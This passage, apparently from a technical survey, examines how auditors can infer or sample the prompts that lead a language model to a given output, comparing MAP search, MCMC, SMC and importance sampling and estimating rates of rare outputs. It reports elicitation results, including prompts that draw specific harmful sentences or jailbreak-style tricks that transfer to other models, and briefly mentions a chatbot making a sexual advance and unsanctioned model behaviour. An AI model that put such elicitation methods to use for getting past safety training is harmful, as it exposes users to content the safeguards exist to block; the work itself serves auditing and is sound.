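Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, attribute bad modes to a small amount of repetitive noise in the training data. Suppose a scientific paper could have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and the data occasionally contain one of ten bad texts instead. The probability is split among so many good abstracts that a perfectly trained model will have a bad text as its mode unless the noise affects fewer than about 8 in $10^{30}$ examples. If a sentence has only 20 good translations, the mode stays good until a third of the data is noise.

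This would explain why Stahlberg and Byrne found empty translations for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens, since longer sentences have more good translations. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) also links the quality of the mode to how many right answers a task allows, comparing translation with grammar correction, which allows few. By this reasoning, a MAP prompt should be safe under a narrow template and risky when the prior covers everything a user could write.

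Noise can also degrade samples without affecting the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. The most probable story has no errors, but samples have ten on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. A language-model prior spreads a little probability over many wrong tokens at every step, so sampled prompts will probably contain more errors than a MAP prompt. If real users make similar errors, these make the sampled prompts more natural.

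Larger models have the same problem with modes. Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode, or most probable reply, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions with the base model LLaMA-7B. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained to follow instructions. When LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty, it often repeated the instruction.

All these results concern outputs, and exact search is much harder for prompts. The last token of a prompt can raise the likelihood of $y$ enormously, so a program can discard a partial prompt only when its prior probability alone is below the best score found for a complete prompt. If that score is $10^{-30}$, far too many partial prompts have a prior probability above it to search them all.

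### Whether a good prior is enough

A defender of optimisation can accept that modes may be odd but argue that sampling adds little when the search has a good prior and a good starting point. They can point to the butler example, where the MAP prompt is an ordinary question.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. For each of their 371 trivia answers, they gave a language model four questions and asked which would most naturally elicit the answer. One question came from their MCMC sampler and the others from three optimisers. The model chose the sampled question 329 times and the best optimiser's question 23 times. Most sampled questions also scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for grammar, while the optimisers' questions most often scored between 0.4 and 0.5.

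The comparison was uneven, though, because only the sampler started from the reverse model's questions. When the optimiser with a fluency term was given the same starting questions, it came close to the sampler on fluency and likelihood, but the judge did not rate the resulting prompts. The judge did not rate the reverse model's original questions either, so the scores can't be used to tell how much of the quality came from sampling. Much of it may have come from the original questions, since the chains accepted only about 2% of proposed edits.

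The sampled questions made the answer somewhat less probable than the human questions did, while prompts optimised without a fluency term made it much more probable. The paper prints four sampled questions with the model's answers, two of which were wrong. For example, the model answered "France" instead of the Triple Entente when asked "was the and fought in ww1 together too?"

No people rated the prompts, and the instructions to the judge named the four methods. Good grammar is also a doubtful measure of whether a user would write something, since one of the human questions was "who has the maximum number of wimbledon singles title".

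Other evidence suggests that a prior removes most of the gibberish but still leaves some strangeness. *RLPrompt* (2022) trains a prompt-writer by reinforcement learning. One of its unconstrained prompts for changing the sentiment of a text was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Adding a fluency constraint greatly lowered perplexity.

The search by Zhou and Ou also used a language-model prior. For the task of naming the larger of two animals, it produced the prompt "take two numbers and find the one that is more significant", which raised accuracy from 51% to 66%. The prompt is readable, but no one would write it to ask for the larger animal.

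Even a search restricted to fluent prompts can choose an unnatural one. Wenliang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many prompts meant to produce positive or negative film reviews. They looked for the prompt that made real reviews of one sentiment most probable under GPT-2 or Gemma 3. The prompt they found did not always have that sentiment.

### Variety and transfer

The case for sampling is better on variety. Hu and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to sample high-probability continuations of a given text. Its samples were more probable and more varied than those from ordinary decoding methods, even when those methods had five times the computation. However, the experiment did not involve inferring prompts.

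Li and colleagues first trained their prompt-writer on a million openings of web pages, each paired with the target model's continuation. This supervised stage approximates posterior sampling, as training on simulated pairs generally does. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares two prompts for the same output and reinforces the one that makes the output more probable. In a third method, they repeated DPO for several rounds, penalising prompts that the prompt-writers from earlier rounds were likely to produce, and combined all the prompt-writers.

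The scores in the table measure how probable the prompts make the target text. The best score counts only the highest-scoring of several prompts for each target. Higher entropy means more varied prompts.

| Prompt-writer | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

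DPO made the average prompt work better but reduced variety by more than half, and some runs produced mostly instructions to repeat the target. Later rounds found other approaches. One prompt elicited the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic" by beginning a quotation from J. K. Rowling and leaving the model to finish it. The combined writer produced the most varied prompts and scored best when it could try several. Li and colleagues did not ask people to rate how natural the prompts were.

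Transfer to other models does not show that a prompt is natural. A natural prompt should transfer, since it should not depend on the quirks of one model, but garbled prompts can transfer too. On 12 of 13 other models, more than half of the garbled prompts from Melamed and colleagues got a faithful answer. *RLPrompt* also reports that prompts found with small models often work as well or better on larger ones.

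The fluent prompts of Li and colleagues did not always transfer to other models. Prompts meant to elicit specific harmful sentences succeeded 98.8% of the time on the model they were trained against, 75.8% on a larger model from the same family, and about 10% on GPT-4o. Eliciting a specific sentence is harder than getting an instruction answered, so these results do not show that fluent prompts transfer worse than garbled ones.

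### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares sampled and optimised prompts that work equally well, under the same prior and from the same starting points. Existing methods would be enough for such an experiment. Zhou and Ou's program already runs a chain at temperature 1 and saves the highest-scoring prompt. The researchers could also save random states from late in the run and compare them with that prompt, without running the target model again.

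A full version would use replies from real conversations as target outputs, so that the inferred prompts could be compared with the user's actual message. For each reply, it would include a maximum-likelihood prompt, a MAP prompt, several sampled prompts and the unedited starting prompt, all obtained using the same amount of compute. It would then compare only prompts that give the reply similar probabilities. Otherwise, the optimised prompts could seem less natural simply because they make the reply more probable.

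Perplexity should be measured with a language model other than the prior, because every method that uses the prior has already optimised for it or sampled from it. To measure typicality, one could check whether the prompts' perplexities are spread like those of real messages, rather than preferring low ones. People would also read an unlabelled mix of the prompts and real messages and guess which ones a user had written.

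If sampled prompts seem natural mainly because of the prior, raters should find MAP prompts about as convincing as samples, and both much more convincing than maximum-likelihood prompts. If typicality also matters, raters should be able to recognise MAP prompts because they are shorter and more generic than real messages.

### When the posterior itself favours contrived prompts

Even a perfect sampler can return prompts that few people would call natural. The prior gives low probability to a prompt that contains the whole of $y$, but every other prompt may have an even lower posterior probability. We can compare prompts by measuring improbability in *nats*, where a text with probability $e^{-c}$ has an improbability of $c$ nats.

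Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $y$ has a surprisal of 60 nats as free text under the prior, and that a "repeat this" instruction around it adds 12 more. The copying prompt then has prior probability $e^{-72}$. The target model nearly always outputs $y$ when given this prompt, so the likelihood is about 1 and the joint weight is about $e^{-72}$. Suppose also that prompts on the subject of $y$ have a total prior probability of $e^{-8}$. Whether they outweigh the copying prompt depends on how likely they are to produce $y$.

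| Probability of $y$ after an on-topic prompt | Total weight of on-topic prompts | Weight of copying | On-topic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-70}$ | $e^{-78}$ | $e^{-72}$ | 0.25% |
| $e^{-50}$ | $e^{-58}$ | $e^{-72}$ | 99.9999% |

The two kinds of prompt have equal weight when on-topic prompts give $y$ a probability of $e^{-64}$, since $8 + 64 = 60 + 12$. Copying prompts therefore have more weight when the target model, even after an on-topic question, is much less likely to write $y$ than the prior is to produce it unprompted. Developers create this situation when they train a model to avoid a certain kind of statement. A posterior sampler is thus most likely to return copies for the outputs that interest auditors most.

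Training can also make the target model refuse to repeat such statements. If it follows the copying prompt only about once in 1,100 tries ($e^{-7}$), copying has a weight of $e^{-79}$. On-topic prompts then have 73% of the posterior even when they give $y$ a probability of only $e^{-70}$.

Copying is a much greater problem for a MAP search, because the on-topic prompts' total weight is split among them. Suppose there are $e^{20}$ on-topic prompts (about 500 million), all equally probable, and each gives $y$ a probability of $e^{-50}$. Each then has a weight of $e^{-58-20} = e^{-78}$, while the copying prompt has a weight of $e^{-72}$, about 400 times more. A perfect MAP search returns the copying prompt. A perfect sampler returns it about once in 1.2 million draws. Both methods use the same prior here, but only sampling gives an ordinary prompt.

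When copying does dominate the posterior, prompts that tell the model to repeat the output are correct samples. If someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot saying something it almost never says, the most likely explanation may well be that they told it to. A copying prompt would then be the right guess for someone trying to recover the hidden prompt, but it is of little use to an auditor who wants to know whether an innocent question could lead to the same reply.

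### Avoiding copies

The auditor can exclude copies by giving zero prior probability to any prompt that shares, say, five consecutive tokens with $y$, so that an MCMC sampler rejects every such candidate. Filtering the samples afterwards would give the same distribution, but with an on-topic share of 0.25% it would discard about 400 samples for each one it kept.

A narrow rule may only replace one kind of bad output with another. Stahlberg and Byrne tried to prevent empty translations by requiring each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, but many were still far too short. Yoshida and colleagues had more success when they fixed the exact length, at values up to 12 tokens. When the length was sufficient, the most probable translations and story endings were nearly always fluent.

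After a plain copy, the workaround with the next highest prior probability may be a misspelt copy with a request to correct it. If its log prior probability is 3 nats lower than a plain copy's and it works with probability $e^{-2}$, its weight is $e^{-77}$, which is still 2.7 times the $e^{-78}$ weight of on-topic prompts. The auditor would have to exclude misspellings as well, then perhaps translations and simple codes.

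Changing the prior may help, but a more realistic prior can make copying more common, because requests to repeat text appear more often in chats than on web pages. If the instruction to repeat had a surprisal of 6 nats instead of 12, copying would have a weight of $e^{-66}$ and would dominate unless on-topic prompts gave $y$ a probability above $e^{-58}$.

Real conversations also include deliberate attempts to get around safety training. Li and colleagues started most of their safety tests with a prompt-writer trained on WildChat, a collection of real chats that they worried contained such attacks. They repeated the training with UltraChat, which is entirely synthetic. The success rate on requests for harmful content stayed at 100% for the model they trained against but fell from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the transferable tricks may therefore have come from real users. Prompts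 with these tricks are natural in the sense that people do send them, even though they look contrived. An auditor who cares only about innocent users therefore needs a prior that covers only those users' messages.

The simplest change is tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power $\lambda$. The weight of copying stays at about $e^{-72}$ because its likelihood is near 1. If each on-topic prompt gives $y$ a probability of $e^{-70}$, the total weight of on-topic prompts becomes $e^{-8-70\lambda}$, which exceeds the weight of copying when $\lambda$ is below about 0.91.

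If $\lambda$ is too low, the samples have little to do with $y$. Suppose almost all of the prior consists of prompts on other subjects, which give $y$ a probability of $e^{-90}$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ their weight is $e^{-45}$ and that of on-topic prompts is $e^{-43}$, so on-topic prompts have 88% of the tempered posterior. Below $\lambda = 0.4$, prompts on other subjects have most of it. The useful range in this example is from 0.4 to 0.91, and an auditor would have to find it by trial and error.

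Setting $\lambda$ above 1 to get more reliable prompts has the opposite effect. Even when on-topic prompts give $y$ a probability of $e^{-50}$, copying dominates once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.28. This may be part of the reason for the repetition that Li and colleagues saw. In their experiment on web text, they gave the fluency term a weight of 0.1 and the entropy term a weight of 0.6. The best possible prompt-writer for that objective samples in proportion to

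$$p_0(x)^{0.1/0.6}\; p(y \mid x)^{1/0.6},$$

so the log-prior counts for a sixth of its usual amount and the log-likelihood for five thirds. A copying prompt that costs 72 nats under the prior is then penalised as if it cost only 12. Li and colleagues also drew 25 prompts for each target and kept the one that worked best, which favours copies further.

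## What sampling costs and how to tell whether it has worked

Methods are better compared by their number of *scorings* than by their number of steps, because a step of a substitution search, a step of a Markov chain and a training update involve very different amounts of work. In one scoring, the target model processes one prompt followed by $y$ and returns the probability of $y$.

Three other uses of computation need to be counted separately. A gradient takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring a prompt, because it also requires a backward pass. Evaluating each new prompt under the prior can nearly double the computation if the prior is as large as the target model. Training a sampler or a twist function takes computation before any samples are drawn.

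Xun and colleagues use a simpler count in their benchmark. Generating a response, scoring a response and taking a gradient on a response each count as one inference. They found the totals accurate to within a factor of two. However, the totals leave out calls to other models, such as one that writes candidate prompts, so they understate the computation used by methods that rely on such calls.

### Reported budgets

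A substitution search that tries 256 replacements per step for 500 steps uses 128,000 scorings and 500 gradients. Metropolis–Hastings needs one scoring per proposal, because it can store the current prompt's score. The chains of Nando Tezoh and colleagues accepted about 2% of proposals, so each accepted edit took about 50 scorings, and ten edits would take at least 500. They say their substitution search ran for a fixed number of steps, but they don't give that number or a scoring budget for any method, so their results can't show which method is best for a given amount of computation.

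SMC with learned twists scores $y$ only once per particle, when the prompt is complete, but training the twists takes a lot of computation. For the very toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 particles in each of 5,000 updates, or five million stories. If trial and error takes 200,000 attempts per very toxic story, it would find about 25 of them in that many draws. For infilling, they used batches of 100 for 5,500 updates. No method took more than nine hours on one graphics processor.

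Zhao and colleagues chose to compare the methods at an equal number of samples, since sampling took most of the time. PPO makes several updates from each batch of samples, four in these experiments, so it made four times as many updates as the other methods.

Running time is not always proportional to the amount of computation. Karan and Du calculate that their sampler, with ten rewriting steps per block, generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. *Power-SMC* (2026) timed the same kind of sampler on three models and found it 18 to 28 times slower than ordinary generation on mathematics problems. The steps of a chain cannot run in parallel because each rewrite depends on whether the previous one was accepted.

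The particles in sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can run side by side. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared SMC with generating four answers and keeping the best. With four particles, weighting and resampling raised the time per mathematics problem only from 6.18 to 6.31 seconds. An auditor can also run many Markov chains side by side, but each chain still has to run long enough that its samples no longer depend on its starting prompt.

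### What each method needs from the target model

| Method | Access to the target model | Scorings of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided substitution search | Weights | One per candidate, plus a gradient per step |
| Langevin dynamics | Weights | A gradient per step, plus one scoring if it has an acceptance step |
| Metropolis–Hastings with proposals from a language model | Probability of $y$ | One per proposal |
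| SMC with learned twists | Probability of $y$ | One per finished particle, plus training |
| GFlowNet | Probability of $y$ | One per training prompt, then none |
| Inverse model trained on simulated pairs | Text only | None, but one generated reply per pair |

Training a GFlowNet takes gradients through the sampler, not through the target model, so the sampler can learn from probabilities that an interface returns. However, the interface must return the probability of text that the auditor supplies, and some interfaces return probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated.

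An auditor who has only text can still draw prompts from the prior, run them and keep those whose reply is $y$. The kept prompts are exact posterior samples, and each takes $1/Z$ runs on average. That is about 176 runs for the butler line, but far too many to be practical for most 50-token replies. An inverse model also needs only text. Suhail and colleagues suggest running each prompt it writes on the target model to see whether the reply matches $y$ or means the same thing. This can confirm that a prompt works, but it doesn't show how much of the posterior consists of prompts like it.

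When the target is a class of outputs, such as all replies that show a certain behaviour, an auditor can estimate a prompt's likelihood by running it, for example, 20 times and taking the share of replies that show the behaviour. Metropolis–Hastings still converges to the exact posterior with such estimates, provided they are unbiased and the program reuses the current prompt's estimate until the chain moves.

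For rarer behaviour, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies SMC to a series of increasingly severe events. It might split a one-in-a-million event into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten given the stage before. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits rare events similarly but moves its particles by Langevin steps, so it needs gradients. Both methods need a score that rises gradually as samples get closer to the event, but a fixed text has no obvious degrees of severity, and a prompt that elicits a close paraphrase of $y$ may not resemble any prompt that elicits $y$ itself.

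### Why reweighting the prior takes so many draws

The simplest way to use likelihoods is to draw prompts from the prior and weight each by $p(y \mid x)$. To see how many draws this takes, let $\rho(x)$ be the factor by which a prompt is more common in the posterior than in the prior:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p_0(x)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{Z}.$$

The average of $\log \rho(x)$ over the posterior is $L$, the KL divergence from posterior to prior. If nearly all posterior prompts have $\rho(x)$ close to $e^L$, then they have a total prior probability of about $e^{-L}$, and the auditor will see one of them in about every $e^L$ draws from the prior.

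Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that roughly $e^L$ draws are necessary and sufficient when $\log \rho(x)$ varies little across the posterior. When $L$ is 20 nats, $e^L$ is about $5 \times 10^8$. At 1,000 scorings per second, that many draws would take between five and six days. At the same rate, 30 nats would take about 340 years.

The theorem also limits how well a smaller sample can do. With $e^{L-t}$ draws, the probability that the estimate of $Z$ reaches at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the true value is at most

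$$e^{-t/2} + \frac{P\big(\log \rho(x) \le L - t/2\big)}{1-\delta},$$

where $x$ comes from the posterior. Suppose that $L = 20$ and that $\log \rho(x)$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. With $e^{10}$ draws, or about 22,000, the estimate has less than a 2% chance of reaching even half of $Z$.

Weighting by likelihood is still far cheaper than waiting for $y$ to appear, because

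$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \log Z.$$

A log-likelihood is never positive, so $e^L$ is at most $1/Z$. In the earlier example, on-topic prompts have a total prior probability of $e^{-8}$, and each gives $y$ a probability of $e^{-50}$. Keeping only exact matches takes $e^{58}$ runs per sample, or about $10^{25}$, which is impossible in practice. Reweighting requires access to probabilities, but it takes only about $e^8$ runs, or 3,000, which can be done in a few seconds.

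The rule is less reliable when the posterior contains very different kinds of prompt. Suppose 90% of the posterior consists of common questions with $\rho = e^5$, and 10% of prompts built around one rare phrase, with $\rho = e^{50}$. Then $L = 0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 50 = 9.5$, so the rule gives about 13,000 draws. That many draws would include about 80 common questions but almost certainly no prompts with the rare phrase, so the estimate would be about $0.9Z$.

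*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for rare events that explains this. In a series of increasingly hard problems with $n$ draws each, the ratio of estimate to truth converges to 1 if and only if $\rho(x)/n$ goes to zero for an $x$ drawn from the conditional distribution, which here is the posterior. This condition applies to almost all of the posterior, whereas an average can hide a small group of prompts with enormous $\rho$.

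### When training pays for itself

Replacing the prior with a trained sampler reduces the divergence, at the price of training. Suppose that a chain needs 5,000 scorings for each nearly independent sample, while a trained sampler needs two million scorings in training and one per sample afterwards. The costs are equal when

$$5{,}000\,N = 2{,}000{,}000 + N,$$

which gives $N \approx 400$. All these numbers are invented. An auditor who wants ten prompts for one output would spend 50,000 scorings on the chain and 40 times as much on training. An auditor who wants ten prompts for each of 1,000 outputs would spend 50 million on chains and about two million on a sampler that covers all of the outputs.

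Each training prompt may also need a forward and backward pass through the sampler. If the sampler is as large as the target model, this adds about three units to every scoring and raises the break-even point to about 1,600 samples.

The calculation also assumes that each sample from the generator is as good as one from the chain. If the auditor corrects the generator with importance weights and needs 130 draws for each effective sample, the break-even point rises only to 411. If the auditor needs 7,000 draws, training never saves compute, because those draws take more compute than running the chain. These are the factors for DPG and the contrastive twists in the infilling experiment, so the quality of the generator can matter much more than the compute needed to train it.

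Karan and Du make a similar comparison for mathematics. Sampling answers to a set of problems with their method takes about as much compute as generating the answers for one round of reinforcement learning on a set of the same size, with eight attempts per problem. Training usually takes more compute than that, so their sampler uses less compute overall for someone who will use the model only briefly.

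### A benchmark with known answers

Most studies of samplers do not measure how close the samples are to the posterior. To measure this, Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model and picked out those with simple features, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. These responses are exact posterior samples. The resulting benchmark has 21 tasks, with features whose probabilities range from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

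Asking a language model for system prompts that might bring out the behaviour, then selecting the best, took little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences. Fine-tuning on examples found by brute force kept improving and caught up after about a million. With the same compute, GFlowNets, contrastive twists and other published training methods were almost never better than this fine-tuning. They failed mostly on the rarest tasks, where they had too few examples to learn from.

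Even plain fine-tuning was far from exact. After about 500,000 inferences, its forward divergence averaged 10 nats, which corresponds to a factor of 22,000 in the number of draws. This average slightly understates the divergence, because the benchmark caps each response's contribution at 50 nats so that a single missed response can't make the score infinite.

The benchmark also supports the exponential rule. Xun and colleagues estimated the probability of the behaviour using 960 draws from each of 4,968 samplers. They compared the error with the number of draws the rule prescribes, allowing for draws that do not show the behaviour. For the 1,394 samplers for which the rule prescribed fewer than 960 draws, the median error was 0.07 nats, or about 7%. The others mostly underestimated the probability, and the shortfall grew with the number of draws prescribed.

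These samplers generate responses to a fixed prompt, so the ranking may not carry over to prompt inference. The methods had only a yes or no for each response to learn from. In prompt inference, a likelihood gives twists and GFlowNets a signal from the start, while plain fine-tuning has no examples to learn from if the target output is very rare. The results show that a method whose optimum is correct may still be far from it after hundreds of thousands of inferences.

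### Checks on small problems

An auditor rarely has exact samples for the output of interest, so must rely on indirect checks. One is to shrink the problem until a program can list every prompt. With 50 allowed tokens and three positions, there are 125,000 prompts, so the auditor can compute the whole posterior and compare it with the sampler's samples. This catches programming errors, such as a missing proposal ratio in the acceptance rule. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports a related test in which divergence from the target distribution fell steadily as the number of MCMC steps rose from one to ten.

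Success on a small problem is weak evidence of success on a large one. When Zhao and colleagues filled in two tokens before a single given token, twists trained by reinforcement learning had a lower forward divergence (0.15) than contrastive or SIXO twists (both 0.25). In the full infilling experiment, the reinforcement learning twists were clearly worse than both. An auditor who relied on the small test would have chosen the wrong method. Such a small problem also can't be used to test whether a chain can cross between distant families of prompts, because every prompt is within three edits of every other.

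For common outputs, estimates can be checked against brute-force sampling instead of enumeration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 samples with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and most agreed closely. But 10,000 ordinary samples will usually miss a one-in-a-million event, so the check is weakest for the rare events that require importance sampling.

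### Chains from different starts

If several chains start from very different prompts and end up with similar collections, their starting points probably no longer affect the results. If the collections still differ, the chains have not run for long enough. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the chains may have missed the same family of prompts.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues compared chains that drew their proposals from an ordinary model with chains that drew them from a reverse model. Both reached the same average value of $-\log p_0(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so the researchers concluded that the sampler mixes well. But every chain started from a question written by the reverse model, so they may all have stayed near such questions. Two very different sets of prompts can also have the same average value.

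The paper interprets the 2% acceptance rate as a sign that the chains start in high-probability regions and make small, precise corrections, but a chain stuck near its starting point would also have a low acceptance rate.

Starting prompts should therefore come from unrelated sources, such as the prior, an optimiser, an inverse model and a person's guesses. Even then, if a family of prompts holds 30% of the posterior but a chain reaches it from only one start in 100, ten chains will all miss it about 90% of the time.

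### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is easy to compute from importance weights. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version that divides the number of samples by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. If one of ten samples has 91% of the weight and the others have 1% each, this version gives about 1.65, compared with 1.21 for the usual formula.

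A low effective sample size reliably indicates a problem, but a high one can be misleading because both formulas use only the prompts that the sampler has found. In the example with the rare phrase, the 80 common questions all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is about 80, and the weights don't show that a tenth of the posterior is missing. A Markov chain has the same problem. Its effective sample size depends on how quickly successive prompts become uncorrelated, so a chain stuck among variations on one question may still have a high value if it moves between them quickly.

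Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of this failure. In the earlier case, with $L = 20$, a standard deviation of 2 and 22,000 draws, prompts with $\log \rho(x)$ below 15 make up only 0.6% of the posterior. Yet with a probability of more than 99%, they make up all of the weighted sample. The auditor would report that every posterior prompt has $\log \rho(x)$ below 15, when very few do. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the same sample, since the draws that would reveal a large variance are missing from it.

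Training curves can also be misleading. The average log-reward ignores variety, so a sampler can improve it by repeating a few high-reward texts. When Xun and colleagues chose GFlowNet checkpoints by highest average log-reward, the chosen samplers had average forward and reverse divergences of 25.5 and 58.1 across 12 tasks. These fell to 10.9 and 14.1 when they instead used an estimate of the reverse divergence and a test of whether the sampler produced the behaviour often enough.

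### Bounds on both sides of log Z

The best available check squeezes $\log Z$ between two estimates. An SMC run gives an unbiased estimate $\hat Z$, but its logarithm is too low on average, because an occasional large overestimate counts for less on a logarithmic scale. For an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues place one exact posterior sample among the particles. The program keeps at least one copy of it through every round of resampling and generates the other particles as usual. A run seeded in this way always contains a good prompt, so $\log \hat Z$ is too high on average:

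$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[\log \hat Z] \;\le\; \log Z \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{seeded}}[\log \hat Z].$$

With a single particle, the lower bound is below the true value by the reverse divergence, and the upper bound is above it by the forward divergence. In the butler example, using the prior as the sampler gives bounds of $-5.92$ and $-4.53$, and the true value is $-5.17$. With more particles, the sum of the two divergences between the posterior and the distribution of a prompt picked from the run is at most the gap between the bounds.

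The upper bound can reveal that a sampler has collapsed. The sampler that always returns the prompt about how murder mysteries end has a lower bound of $-5.81$, which looks reasonable, but 47% of exact samples are different prompts, and any one of them makes the upper bound infinite.

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to compare samplers on the very toxic stories, and twist-induced proposals did best. They averaged 20 runs for each point, with a randomly chosen exact sample in each run. When plain importance sampling from the model produced no toxic story, it gave a lower bound of about $-36$, an artefact of replacing zero weights with $10^{-16}$, whose logarithm is $-36.8$.

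The exact sample is hard to get. A simulated prompt-reply pair provides one, but only for whatever reply the target model happens to give. An auditor who has chosen a rare reply usually has no exact sample for it, and bounds that are good for typical replies may not be good for that one.

The upper bound is no longer guaranteed if the run is seeded with the best prompt that a chain or an optimiser has found. Suppose the sampler never finds a family with 30% of the posterior, and the seed comes from the other 70%. As the number of particles grows, both estimates settle at $\log(0.7Z)$, which is 0.36 nats too low, so the gap between them disappears even though the family is still missing. Exact seeds can miss a small family too. With 20 seeded runs, there is about a 36% chance that no seed comes from a family with 5% of the posterior.

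Another check needs no exact samples and can use prompts from any source. Since $Z$ is a sum of positive terms, it is at least as large as the total of $p_0(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ over any set of distinct prompts. Suppose a sampler estimates $Z$ at $e^{-60}$, and a colleague thinks of a prompt for which prior times likelihood is $e^{-57}$. The estimate is then too low by a factor of at least 20, and the sampler has missed most of the posterior. The check is much less sensitive when the sampler has missed a family of millions of wordings, because each wording adds almost nothing to the total.

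## What an auditor can conclude from sampled prompts

An auditor needs only one working prompt, from any source, to show that the target model can produce $y$. Posterior samples show which kinds of prompt are most likely to have produced $y$. To state how often $y$ occurs when prompts come from a stated prior, the auditor also has to estimate $Z$.

### Possible outputs and likely causes

At temperature 1, a model gives every text some probability after every prompt, so the claim that it can produce $y$ means little on its own. The auditor also has to report the likelihood of $y$ given the prompt, or the number of replies drawn before $y$ appeared. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the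 requests.

One example shows that a question about murder mysteries can lead to "The butler did it." Showing that most people who get this line had asked such a question requires posterior samples, because the claim is about proportions. If 30 of 100 independent samples are of one kind, the 95% confidence interval for that kind's share of the posterior is about 21% to 39%.

An auditor can't use prompts from a search to estimate how common an attribute is in users' prompts, because the proportions depend on how the search works. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), for example, describes a program called SURF that starts from a written description of a failure. It searches over attributes of prompts and concentrates on combinations that reliably produce the failure. This is a good way to discover what triggers a failure, but an attribute that appears in most of the final prompts may be rare among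 users.

A prompt's share of the posterior is different from its likelihood, though the two are easily confused. In the butler example, 53% of the people who get the line asked how murder mysteries end, but only 1% of the people who ask that question get the line.

A kind of prompt can also have a large share of the posterior simply because it is common. For any kind $F$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(F \mid y)}{p_0(F)} = \frac{p(y \mid F)}{Z}.$$

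Dividing the posterior share by the prior share therefore gives how many times as often $F$ leads to $y$ as prompts in general do. For the question about how murder mysteries end, the ratio is $0.527/0.3$, or about 1.76. If polite prompts make up 80% of both the posterior samples and the prior, they lead to $y$ no more often than other prompts.

Even a high ratio doesn't establish a cause. The user who received a sexual advance had asked about grout cleaner and mentioned being tired, and either detail might have mattered. To find out, the auditor can delete one detail at a time and recompute the likelihood. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues) measures how 12 features of a model's situation affect its unsanctioned behaviour. It also guards against circular analysis, which is using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. An auditor who notices a pattern in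 100 sampled prompts should likewise test it on new prompts.

### Estimating the rate

An auditor cannot work out from posterior samples alone how often the model produces the output when prompts are drawn from the prior. That rate is the normalizing constant $Z$. If every likelihood fell to a tenth of its value, $Z$ would also fall to a tenth, but the posterior would stay the same.

The average importance weight of prompts drawn from a sampler $q$ estimates $Z$, because

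$$Z = \sum_x q(x)\, \frac{p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x)}{q(x)} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[w(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x)}{q(x)},$$

as long as $q$ gives some probability to every prompt that contributes to the sum. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log Z \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log w(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

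The right-hand side is the usual objective for training a prompt-writer. It is also useful in an audit because the bound holds for every $q$, however badly trained. A developer can still object to the prior, but does not need to trust the sampler to accept the result.

Suppose a sampler returns each of the two questions about murder mysteries half the time and never returns the other two prompts. The bound gives $\log Z \ge -5.32$, so the rate is at least 0.49%. The average weight converges to 0.50%. Both figures are below the true rate of 0.57% because the sampler misses part of the posterior.

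The estimate from a finite sample can also give a lower limit on the true rate, $Z$. Weights are never negative and their mean is at most $Z$, so by Markov's inequality the estimate exceeds $20Z$ at most one time in 20. An auditor can divide the estimate by 20 and state with 95% confidence that $Z$ is higher than the result. No similar rule gives an upper limit, because a sampler can miss nearly all of $Z$ without any sign that it has.

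Posterior samples become useful again when the auditor wants the rate for a different population of users. If $p_1$ is the new population's distribution over prompts and $Z_1$ its rate, then

$$\frac{Z_1}{Z} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}\!\left[\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

Suppose that on a site for crime readers, both questions about murder mysteries are twice as common and requests for something funny make up only 20% of prompts. The average ratio is then about 1.81, so the rate rises from 0.57% to 1.03%. The auditor can calculate this without running the target model again. The formula fails if the new users send prompts that had zero probability under the old prior.

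### Rare outputs with known rates

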